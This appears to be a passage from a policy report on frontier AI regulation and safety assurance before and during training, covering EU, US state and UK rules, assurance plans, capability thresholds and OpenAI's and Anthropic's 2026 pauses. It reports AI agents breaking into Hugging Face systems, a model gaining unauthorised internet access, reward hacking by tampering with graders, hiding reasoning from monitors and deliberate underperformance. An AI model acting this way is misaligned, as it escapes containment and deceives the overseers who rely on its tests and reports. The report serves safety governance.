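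Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits beginning in 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Such an audit can show whether a developer complied, but not whether its framework was strict enough. It may also come too late for a particular model, because a company can train, release and replace one between audits. Annual audits would be most useful for finding recurring problems, such as tests that finish after the decisions they were meant to inform.

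### What is due when

The table sets out the main duties. New York's entry is brief because its law so closely resembles California's.

| Law | Trigger | Document | Who receives or checks it | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Two weeks after the compute threshold is met or known to be coming | Notification | European Commission | None |
| | Four weeks after notification (code signatories) | Safety framework | AI Office | None |
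| | Placing the model on the market (code signatories) | Model report | AI Office | None beforehand; the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | Placing on the market or first use, from 2 December 2027 | Technical documentation; conformity assessment | Usually the provider itself; a notified body for some biometric systems | A notified body can refuse a certificate |
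| EU, high-risk systems in regulated products | The same, from 2 August 2028 | The same, under the rules for the product | Often a notified body | The same |
| California | Starting to train a frontier model, for large developers | Published framework | The public | None |
| | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | The public | None |
| | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessments of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | None |
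| New York | As in California, from January 2027 | Framework and reports | The public; a state office | None |
| Illinois | Every year from 2028 | Compliance audit | An independent auditor | The audit judges compliance and does not license a release |

The earlier example shows how late the evidence comes. The developer plans to pretrain a model from March to June 2027, finish training in September, let staff use it from November and release it in December. Suppose it is a large company, has signed the EU code, and approves a computing budget above both thresholds on 15 January. It must notify the Commission by 29 January. If it notifies on that day and has no framework yet, it must confirm one by 26 February. California also requires a framework by the time training starts in March.

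After that, the company does not have to send an authority any findings about this model until December, unless there is a reportable incident. The California summary could come later. If the company sent its last one at the end of October, just before staff started using the model, the next is due at the end of January 2028, a month after release. By September the company has made nearly every choice about data and training, so the authorities will read about the model when its design is hard to change.

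During training, the law mostly relies on the company to follow its own framework. This is an improvement on voluntary frameworks because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published rules. But the company can relax those rules as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

### The proposals for earlier control

Britain has no law of this kind. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) found that existing UK laws apply to AI mainly at the point of deployment, and that regulators cannot test a system before its release or prevent that release.

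In November 2026 another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposed powers that would start earlier. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. One is insufficient control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models before release. Another is the absence of proof of safety before release. The committee also points out that the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, depends on companies' cooperation and is not a regulator. Nobody has to act if the institute and a company reach different conclusions about a model.

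The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. As the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the plan, the regulator could:

- pause high-risk training and testing
- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
- delay or prohibit deployment
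- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control

Developers would have to undergo an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deploying a high-risk system. A material change in the system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a reassessment. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from the institute.

A power to pause training would go further than anything in the EU or American laws, and would resemble ONR's power over a nuclear site. But without a right to see results during training, the new regulator might not know that something was wrong, and would probably use the power only after an incident. The committee calls for statutory access to models, which would help if it included checkpoints.

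Geography is a further difficulty, as the committee acknowledges, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could refuse to let such a company deploy a model to British users, but it could not easily stop a training run in Texas. It could, however, require evidence from the training period as a condition of deployment, so a company that wanted British customers would have to collect that evidence during training.

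The committee held the inquiry's first hearing on 13 October and published the report, the first of a series, on 18 November. The government's approach has so far been softer. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

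In the United States, Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill, according to a Reuters summary of Politico's reporting that CNA carried in October 2026. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine a company and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the federal government could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

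Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, said the bill would also require developers to test their models and publish the findings.

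The developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, but Anthropic's draft bill shifts it to the government. The developer may proceed unless the government persuades a judge that disaster is imminent. That protects companies from an arbitrary or politically motivated ban, which is a reasonable concern when the government is also a customer. But it makes the power to stop a developer hard to use during training. A checkpoint that seems likely to become dangerous after two more months of reinforcement learning may pose no imminent risk, even though this is when changing the plan would be easiest.

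The 72-hour limit also starts late, since it runs from the end of an assessment. If an assessment began two weeks before a release and took a month, the warning would arrive after the public had the model. Tying evaluations to steps in development, as well as to a regular cycle, would fix this.

Tam notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would also require independent audits, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down a dangerous system. None has become law.

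For now, federal policy relies mostly on voluntary measures. The best known is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor and committee could improve the evidence a company collects during training, if the company lets them see it in time. But the accord is not legally binding, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

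### The case against earlier duties

A legal duty to produce evidence before or during training would cost money, mostly through waiting. If a computing cluster costs $3 million a day, a two-week wait for a decision costs $42 million, not counting the paperwork. A rich company can absorb that more easily than a new one, so the rule could give an advantage to the companies it was meant to restrain. California partly avoids this by reserving its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. A regulator could also shorten the wait by doing most of its review before the training run. Cost is therefore a strong objection to slow approvals, but a much weaker one to requiring a company to file a plan it should be writing anyway.

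Technology companies also object that AI never reaches a final version. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) report in *AI & Human Rights* that these companies worry heavy regulation would stifle innovation because developers keep updating their systems after release. A law that demanded a full assessment for every update would be unworkable. That is a reason to define carefully which updates require one, but not to wait until release for the first evidence, since a system that is never final has no obvious later date to wait for.

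Secrecy is a harder problem. Evidence produced before training would reveal a company's data, methods and budget when rivals would most like to know them. Evidence produced during training might describe an unfixed weakness. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how much information about incidents should become public when it could help attackers. Under California's law, developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they keep the full version for five years. Under the EU code, developers send the model report to the AI Office and need not publish it in full.

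Confidential filing only helps if the regulator can keep the filings secret. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. An agency that held every frontier developer's training plans would be a very attractive target. It could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive material on each developer's premises and keeping only its conclusions.

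Lawmakers may also write rules before anyone knows what they should be. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, discusses proposals to pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. He asks whether using a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline would count, and doubts anyone could enforce a ban without a clear answer.

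The companies' own history supports him. If a legislature had copied one of their testing schedules based on effective compute into law in 2023, developers might still be following it, even though the companies have since loosened or dropped those schedules. The EU and California thresholds also count compute and could become outdated in the same way.

A law can avoid some of this by setting when evidence is due and leaving what the evidence must contain to documents that officials can update. It could require every frontier developer to file its planned tests and pass marks before training, and to follow them or explain why not. Methods could then improve without new legislation. But a company could file a plan that is too easy to meet, so a competent reviewer needs the power to reject it.

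The strongest objection to an early hold point in the United States is that the government may not have enough qualified reviewers. The federal centre that works on AI standards receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. With too few reviewers, a hold point would either delay every training run or become a formality. The second outcome may be worse, because a company could then cite an official approval that involved no real scrutiny.

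Private evaluators could fill part of the gap, but someone has to pay them. Lorica compares them to credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while collecting fees from the banks that sold them. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Funding evaluators through a levy on developers, and having a public body choose the evaluator for each assessment, would remove most of that incentive.

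Lorica is much less sceptical about the security of training environments, where he thinks concrete requirements make sense. He also wants companies to monitor for unauthorised activity by AI agents and report serious incidents involving unreleased models. These duties avoid most of the objections above because they do not depend on forecasting a model's abilities, a small agency could check many of them, and incidents such as the Hugging Face breach have already shown why they are needed. Lawmakers could therefore require evidence of containment before training begins without first settling how to measure dangerous capabilities. Giving regulators the legal power to refuse a training run because of what the finished model might be able to do is harder to justify until they have the staff to judge that forecast.

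## Before training: what can be planned, argued and fixed in advance

Before a training run starts, a developer can finish its assurance plan and the parts of its safety case that do not depend on the new model.

### Writing the assurance plan

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe how to write an assurance plan for AI systems in the US military. They want developers to begin early in development where possible, and they give eight steps:

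1. Open the plan, with objectives, resources and a timeline.
2. Describe the need that the system will meet.
3. Document the system, including foreseeable misuse.
4. Record what is specific to AI, such as the models, the data and who is accountable.
5. Define the claims.
6. Decide what evidence each claim needs, and how reviewers will accept or reject the argument.
7. Assign the work, with roles, dates and resources.
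8. Write the rules for keeping the assurance current, including how to handle modifications and incidents.

The process covers everything from data analysis to unmanned vehicles and sets no thresholds, so a frontier developer has to add them, along with conditions for stopping the run. The table uses invented details to show what a plan might contain for the earlier example, in which a developer pretrains a model from March to June 2027.

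| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Pretraining from 1 March to 30 June 2027 at one named site, with a fixed computing budget and list of data sources; no tools or internet access |
| Claim | The run will pause before the model's hacking ability becomes dangerous, and outsiders cannot realistically steal the weights |
| Evidence | January: report on a simulated break-in; forecast from earlier models. Monthly from April: hacking tests on a checkpoint |
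| Threshold | The model completes half of the hacking tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours; experts consider 40 hours dangerous |
| Stopping conditions | The model reaches the threshold; a test is more than three days late; testers cannot explain a result; anyone finds an unauthorised copy of the weights |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety or a named deputy, neither of whom reports to the training team |
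| Changes | A new data source, site or tool needs a new decision, as does any change to the threshold |

The plan's scope is deliberately narrow. If it covered "our next model" in general, a reviewer could not tell which decision it was meant to support. The developer will need further claims before reinforcement learning begins, because that stage will give the model tools.

The developer should plan to stop training when a test is broken or missing, as well as when the model scores high, because otherwise training would continue while nobody knew what the model could do. The developer should also write down what has to happen before training resumes. Otherwise the pause may end when the launch date gets close, even if nobody has solved the problem.

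Kapusta and colleagues want rules on what a request for a modification must contain, how reviewers will handle it and how someone will check that the right version is running. They name retraining as a common modification. For a change to a threshold, the record should also show whether anyone had already seen the test results. A developer may have a good reason to raise a threshold after seeing them, for example if the test tasks turn out to be much easier than experts thought, but someone outside the training team should approve the change.

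### What a developer can support before the run

The best early evidence is about containment, because the site, network and security staff already exist. Outside testers can try to break in. If the developer has existing models try to escape, it should record how capable those models were, so that reviewers know when a stronger checkpoint needs a new test.

A developer can also support claims about its data. It can run its filters on a sample, have experts count the dangerous documents that get through, and train a small model on the filtered data to see what it learns. If few documents about making pathogens get through, for example, the developer can claim that the dataset contains little of that material. It can't conclude that the finished model will know little about pathogens, because a large model might piece the information together from ordinary textbooks.

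Staffing claims are the easiest to check. The developer can name its testers and show how much time and computing power they will have. This shows that the tests can take place on schedule, but not that they are any good.

Forecasts from earlier models can support claims that a new model's results will fall within a range. Developers train a series of small models, measure how well each predicts text, and extend the resulting curve to the new model's larger computing budget. The curve is usually smooth, so they can forecast this score fairly well. Particular abilities are harder to forecast, in the case of multiple-choice tests because the score depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

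*Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) covers tasks in which a model writes its own solution to a math or programming problem and gets several attempts. It proposes three ways to predict the success rate of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. The prediction can be based on pretraining compute, on model and dataset size, or on the probability that the models trained with less compute assign to a known correct solution. The last method could help predict dangerous abilities, because that probability may rise measurably even in models that still fail the task every time. But it requires a known correct solution, which nobody has for a new kind of attack.

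Before training, a developer cannot show that the finished model will lack a particular ability, that it will be honest with its testers, that people will be able to monitor its reasoning, or that safeguards built for an earlier model will work on it. The developer should list these as open claims and name, for each one, the test that will settle it and the step that has to wait for the result.

### When abilities appear only after training

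Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why traditional safety cases fit AI poorly. They write that an AI model's capabilities are "discovered after training rather than defined before it". The model's behaviour can also change with scale, further training or the wording of its instructions, and some problems appear only in tests that resemble real use. An argument written before training could therefore address the wrong hazards.

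According to Lee and colleagues, developers can use a risk assessment at the design stage to set out the claims and the evidence each one requires, then add test results as they arrive. A developer can therefore settle which tests to run and what each result will lead to before it can draw conclusions about the model.

Choosing those tests is difficult, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, showed in an essay published on 22 November 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he measures how well OpenAI's models predict text by the logarithm of perplexity, for which lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Models below 0.8 showed major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which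 score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

These scores differ only slightly. If they are natural logarithms, a model with a score of 0.91 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). At 0.76, it is choosing between about 2.1. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76 and began getting answers to long-standing questions, one after another.

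OpenAI saw the change quickly because it had kept posing unsolved problems. But the stronger model already existed by then, so containment has to hold even if a model turns out more capable than forecast. A plan should also set aside time for testers to explore without a script, and should treat any serious ability that isn't on the list as a reason to pause.

A plan based only on the size of the pretraining run would miss some abilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that developers were turning to "reasoning", in which a model uses more computation to produce each answer, and that rules aimed at pretraining could become less effective. He also saw growing evidence that gains from pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which looks less convincing now that OpenAI reports steep improvements in its pretraining scores in 2026. His warning about reasoning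 still holds, and a developer should plan separate tests for models that are given more computation per answer.

### The dispute over a pretraining safety case

Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute propose a separate pretraining safety case. Feakins and colleagues object to this because they think a safety case is useful for evaluating the whole system.

Suppose a pretraining team shows that its run is safe because the model is on a sealed network, where nobody can reach it during the run. The team therefore leaves detailed virology papers in the training data. The reinforcement learning team then has to train the model not to use this knowledge, and the release team has to rely on filters to catch what that training missed. Each team can defend its own safety case, but the company ends up with a model that is more dangerous than necessary.

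The two groups also differ over evidence about the developer itself, such as its safety culture and how it trains its staff. Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues as implying that such evidence matters only for less capable systems, and argue instead that more capable systems have a greater need for a safe organisation around them. This evidence matters a great deal before training, because the organisation can be assessed before the model exists. Even a good organisation can be surprised by the model it builds, so this evidence can support permission to start a run but is little help in predicting what the run will produce.

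Hilton and colleagues ask how far current training methods encourage models to deceive. Feakins and colleagues, who differ with them on other points, agree that a safety case should address this question.

A separate pretraining document does the most harm if it ends when the training run ends. A continuous safety case with dated versions avoids this only if the pretraining version lists every choice that makes a later claim harder to support. In the virology example, the pretraining team would have to write that its choice of data leaves the release team dependent on filters, and the release team would have to agree to this before the run started.

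Some researchers would make the safety case a condition of training. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that companies make a safety case at least before further development, internal deployment and release. He suggests they could also promise not to train or deploy further until the safety case proves that the system is safe. He concedes that current AI safety cases are closer to best guesses than to proof. Taken literally, his condition would therefore stop frontier training, though companies might instead call weak arguments proof. A better condition would be to show only that the next stage of training is safe to conduct.

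### How early to act

A developer that waits until a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability will probably act too late, because the model's abilities can grow between tests and while engineers build safeguards. The illustrative calculation below estimates how much earlier the developer should act. It is not an industry standard.

Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months, that tests are *I* months apart and that safeguards take *L* months to build. In the worst case, the model falls just short of the level for action at one test. The developer finds out at the next test, *I* months later, and has safeguards *L* months after that. By then the model's ability has grown by a factor of 2^((I+L)/d). To stay below the dangerous level, the developer must act when the model reaches this fraction of it:

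2^(−(I+L)/d)

If ability doubles every four months, tests are six months apart and safeguards take three months to build, up to nine months can pass before the safeguards are ready. Ability grows almost fivefold in that time, so the developer must act at 21% of the dangerous level. The last column of the table applies each result to the 40-hour danger level in the example plan.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Act at | In the example |
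|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 3 months | 41% | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21% | 8 hours |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 12.5% | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 50% | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 1 month | None; already built | 84% | 34 hours |

These doubling times are realistic. METR measures the length of tasks that models complete 50% of the time, and found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about three months (89 days) when counting only from 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. A particular dangerous ability may grow faster or slower, so a cautious developer would use the shortest plausible figure.

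The pace can also change between plans. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. When the pace doubles, the doubling time halves and the fraction in the formula is squared, so a developer that used to act at 41% would have to act at 17%.

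Doubling times measured in months come from comparing models released over several years, so they are a poor guide to how fast ability grows within a training run. In a few months of training, a new model can go from no ability to more than its predecessor had. Suppose the forecast in the example is that hacking ability could double every month late in pretraining. The plan pauses the run at the threshold, and the model's ability largely stops growing when training stops, so the developer only has to allow for the month between tests. It can therefore act at 50% of the dangerous level, which is the plan's 20-hour threshold. If training continued during the three months needed to build safeguards, the developer would have to allow for four months of growth and act at about 6%, or two and a half hours.

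The formula assumes steady growth. A model at 15% of the dangerous level in one test will exceed that level if it improves eightfold before the next. Pachocki's account of mathematics suggests that such jumps can happen, and no fixed margin covers a jump of unknown size. More frequent tests shorten the time before someone notices a jump, and strong containment limits the harm in the meantime.

The rule also fails if tests understate what the model can do. If a test captures only half of the model's ability, a measured 20 hours corresponds to a real 40, which uses up the whole margin. Testers can estimate the shortfall by giving the same model better tools, more attempts and more time, and measuring how much its score rises. If the score doubles, the developer should halve the threshold for the original test. This correction will be too small if the model deliberately underperforms or if outsiders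 later find a much better way to use it.

### Early-warning abilities

A developer can also look for simpler skills without which a model cannot do something dangerous. Pistillo, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calls these "precursory capabilities" and proposes using them as "penultimate redlines". To carry out a cyberattack without human help, for example, a model might need to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it and recover when a step fails. If good tests show that the model lacks one of these skills, it cannot carry out the whole attack alone.

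A model that has all the known skills may still fail to combine them, so having them is a reason to test more closely and prepare safeguards, not proof of danger. The absence of a skill is reassuring only if the skill is necessary. A model that cannot find new flaws, for example, might buy knowledge of one from a criminal or use a published flaw that the victim has not fixed.

Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a shared list of these skills, which companies would then adopt in their safety frameworks. Observers could check a company's tests more easily, and each serious risk would have several levels instead of one vague threshold. He acknowledges the main objection, that researchers may not understand AI abilities well enough to write an accurate list, and that abilities may change faster than a committee can work, since an international standard usually takes about three years.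 He answers that companies could begin with the parts they already agree on, through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and leave standards bodies to refine the list later.

That is a sensible way to begin, but a developer could pass every test on an incomplete list and stop looking. In an assurance plan, the developer should use these skills to decide when to test more often. In the example, it could move from monthly to weekly tests once the model can reliably exploit a flaw that someone else has found, because a jump in ability would then be more likely.

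### What to tell governments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to share details with trusted bodies, including their home governments, when they could not publish them. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what this could mean before a run begins. He suggests that a company could share:

- the expected start and end dates and the amount of computation
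- a description of the pretraining data, including any biological sequences
- the ability it expects, and whether the model may approach a risk threshold
- how it will monitor abilities and risks during the run
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and what powers it
- its physical, personnel and computer security
- who will test the model, with what support and for how long

A government could use the dates to reserve its own testers, and could help protect the site from spies. It could also check the figures against one another. Computation, training time and dataset size should be roughly in proportion, and officials could use them together to estimate how capable the model will be. If a company planned to use a huge amount of computation but expected hardly any gain in ability, officials would have a reason to ask why. After training, they could check whether the company used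 the testers it had promised and gave them enough time to match its commitment.

Belfield considers the burden small because companies already hold all this information. He takes commercial secrecy more seriously and suggests two levels of detail for sensitive subjects. A company might state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and privately tell the government which level it has reached on the five-level security scale defined by RAND, a research institute. He doubts that hiding a site's location achieves much, because satellite images can often show the power supply of a very large cluster.

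Forecasts are more awkward to share than dates, because a company that expects to be held to its prediction may make it too vague to be proved wrong. Officials could ask for a range with a stated probability, such as a 90% chance that the model will complete hacking tasks of 5 to 25 hours. Over several models, they could then check how often the company's ranges were right.

Few of these disclosures are required. Belfield cites reporting requirements under a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and the EU's early notice mainly concerns the size of the run. Belfield says little about what companies should report during training. A company could agree to tell the government privately whenever a run departs from the plan, for instance when a test is late, a result falls outside the forecast range or a checkpoint shows an ability that serves as an early warning. Officials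 would then receive only a few short messages, each of which they might need to act on.

### The proposals of November 2026

The perplexity limits Pachocki proposed in his essay would stay in place until monitoring improves. His example of a sufficient improvement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He thinks AI could help speed up pretraining as soon as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to improve fast enough to keep up. He also wants common standards for red-teaming safety cases (having people try to break the argument) before a model's first use.

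Pachocki has not proposed a number for the first limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation about where new abilities might appear, not the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt. According to The Vanguard USA, neither his essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to the idea.

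On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on superintelligence, with proof of safeguards at each limit. They warned that people might struggle to control even a well-intentioned system if it far exceeded human understanding, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve.

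Developers can forecast perplexity fairly well, unlike most measures of ability, so a company could estimate before a run whether and roughly when the model will cross a limit, and schedule the proof for that date. Some of the proof would still have to wait, because nobody can show that people can monitor a model that does not exist. A practical arrangement would be to train to just below the limit, pause, test the monitoring on that checkpoint and continue only if it works. Later training and longer reasoning would need their own limits.

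Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposals on the same day. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that he wants the law to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they considered the risks unacceptable. This goes much further than the draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress, which would require the government to persuade a judge that a grave risk was imminent. Under Amodei's proposals, the main decision would come before training, so regulators would need to be able to judge a forecast of the model's risks.

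Amodei also said that Anthropic's six-week delay moves the start of pretraining from November to January. The company is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number measures how much work Anthropic has done, not how many serious problems remain. Mathur also reports that the company now assesses major algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training, which is the kind of rule on changes that belongs in an assurance plan.

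Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock market filing on 26 October. The filing makes the delay more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but it does not help anyone judge whether the delay was long enough.

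Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WSOC-TV. That amounts to a hold point before pretraining, with Anthropic as the only judge. Anthropic could still improve it before the run begins by giving an outside evaluator a dated list of the security and alignment work it considers necessary, with a pass mark for each item. The evaluator could then report whether training started before the work was finished. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and they could do this job.

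## During training: deciding whether a run may continue

A developer relies on a forecast when it approves a training run. Once the model is partly trained, someone has to decide whether it still fits that approval. During reinforcement learning (RL), this decision also affects outsiders, because a model with tools can harm them well before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives the emergence of risks during development as a reason for new technical practices.

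*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum on its members' practices, notes that people with few resources can usually do serious harm with a model only after a wide release. A developer can therefore test for that kind of misuse closer to launch, but it needs earlier evidence about abilities that might let a model act unexpectedly on its own or deceive its testers, and about abilities that would make the weights worth stealing.

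### Testing a model that is still changing

A large company runs too many experiments to test every model thoroughly. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute from detailed tests, except for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. They also ask research teams about planned improvements to the algorithms, which a compute limit would miss.

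During the run, some developers use quick automated tests, which the Forum calls leading indicators. These developers might track how well the model predicts scientific text, run part of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), or give partial credit for the early steps of a task the model can't yet finish. Some have begun building dashboards that show the results in real time.

Testers look for results that break the pattern set by earlier models. Suppose a company's last three models each gained about five points on a biology benchmark between the same two stages of training, and the new one gains 15. Testers can't tell from the score what the model could do in a laboratory, but the jump is a good reason to start closer testing. An unexpectedly low score is also a good reason, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. If closer testing confirms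 a dangerous ability, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the run, restrict who may use the model, or add safeguards before employees can use it.

Comparing a new model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing for a skill that an attacker would need, such as expert-level troubleshooting of virology experiments, takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are surprising. The most realistic tests simulate much of an attack. For example, testers might have beginners attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. These studies need so many resources that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model.

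If training continues during a two-week test, the results describe an older version of the model. In the earlier example, hacking ability could double every month late in pretraining, experts considered 40-hour tasks dangerous, and a developer testing monthly could set its threshold for acting at 20 hours. That threshold assumed immediate results. With a two-week wait, up to a month and a half can pass between the last checkpoint found to be below the threshold and the next result, and ability could grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The developer would have to lower the threshold to about 14 hours or pause the run during testing.

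Pausing a training run leaves expensive computers idle, so developers have a reason to keep tests short. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing nearly final models. Automation saves time mostly on the quick tests.

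A checkpoint can also look weaker than it is. A model fresh from pretraining may do badly on a benchmark only because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still have abilities that an attacker could bring out. Some companies therefore keep versions that refuse less just for testing, and may fine-tune them further for the ability being tested. Some are exploring whether they can test one checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measurements to confirm that later versions have stayed close to it. The Forum does not consider these methods reliable yet, so a developer still needs a safety margin.

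The Forum describes decision-makers who are separate from the testers, have the authority to stop training, and formally accept the remaining risk. Capability tests give them only part of the information they need, because a test can show that a model is good at hacking without showing whether it will try to hack anything or whether the training environment would contain it. The Forum's report doesn't cover alignment or the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 to work on them.

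### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by stopping all work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume.

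On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, so the company could not wait until release to act. Later that month, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cited the July incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while the company trained and tested on a smaller scale.

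OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. The smaller-scale training was meant to provide more evidence of alignment before the large run. Starting small is sensible because it can reveal unwanted behaviour with less compute. But a small run can't rule out such behaviour in a large one, since new behaviour may appear only in a more capable model.

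On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that it should not have had. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported, citing the company's November account. According to The Insider, a Russian-language news site, a monitoring model detected the incident, and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled that month, was not among the paused models.

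The September incident came about a month after OpenAI had reinforced its environments. A safety case approved in August that relied on containment alone would therefore have failed within weeks. One that also relied on monitoring would have done better, because the monitor detected the containment failure. But the monitor could report the problem only after the model had reached the internet, so good containment is still necessary.

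### The guidelines of 28 September

During the 11-day halt, OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases. It wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The technical part would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

In the part on alignment training, a developer would explain how it avoids rewarding bad behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that grades its work, and the reward then reinforces that behaviour. OpenAI recommends having both AI agents and people check the training tasks for such loopholes, and adjusting the automated graders to penalise models that exploit them.

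According to The Indian Express, graders should not see the model's chain of thought. If graders penalize a model for its reasoning, it may learn to hide its intentions without giving them up, which would leave monitors with less evidence. A developer has to make this choice before the run, because it can't easily restore honest reasoning afterwards except by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

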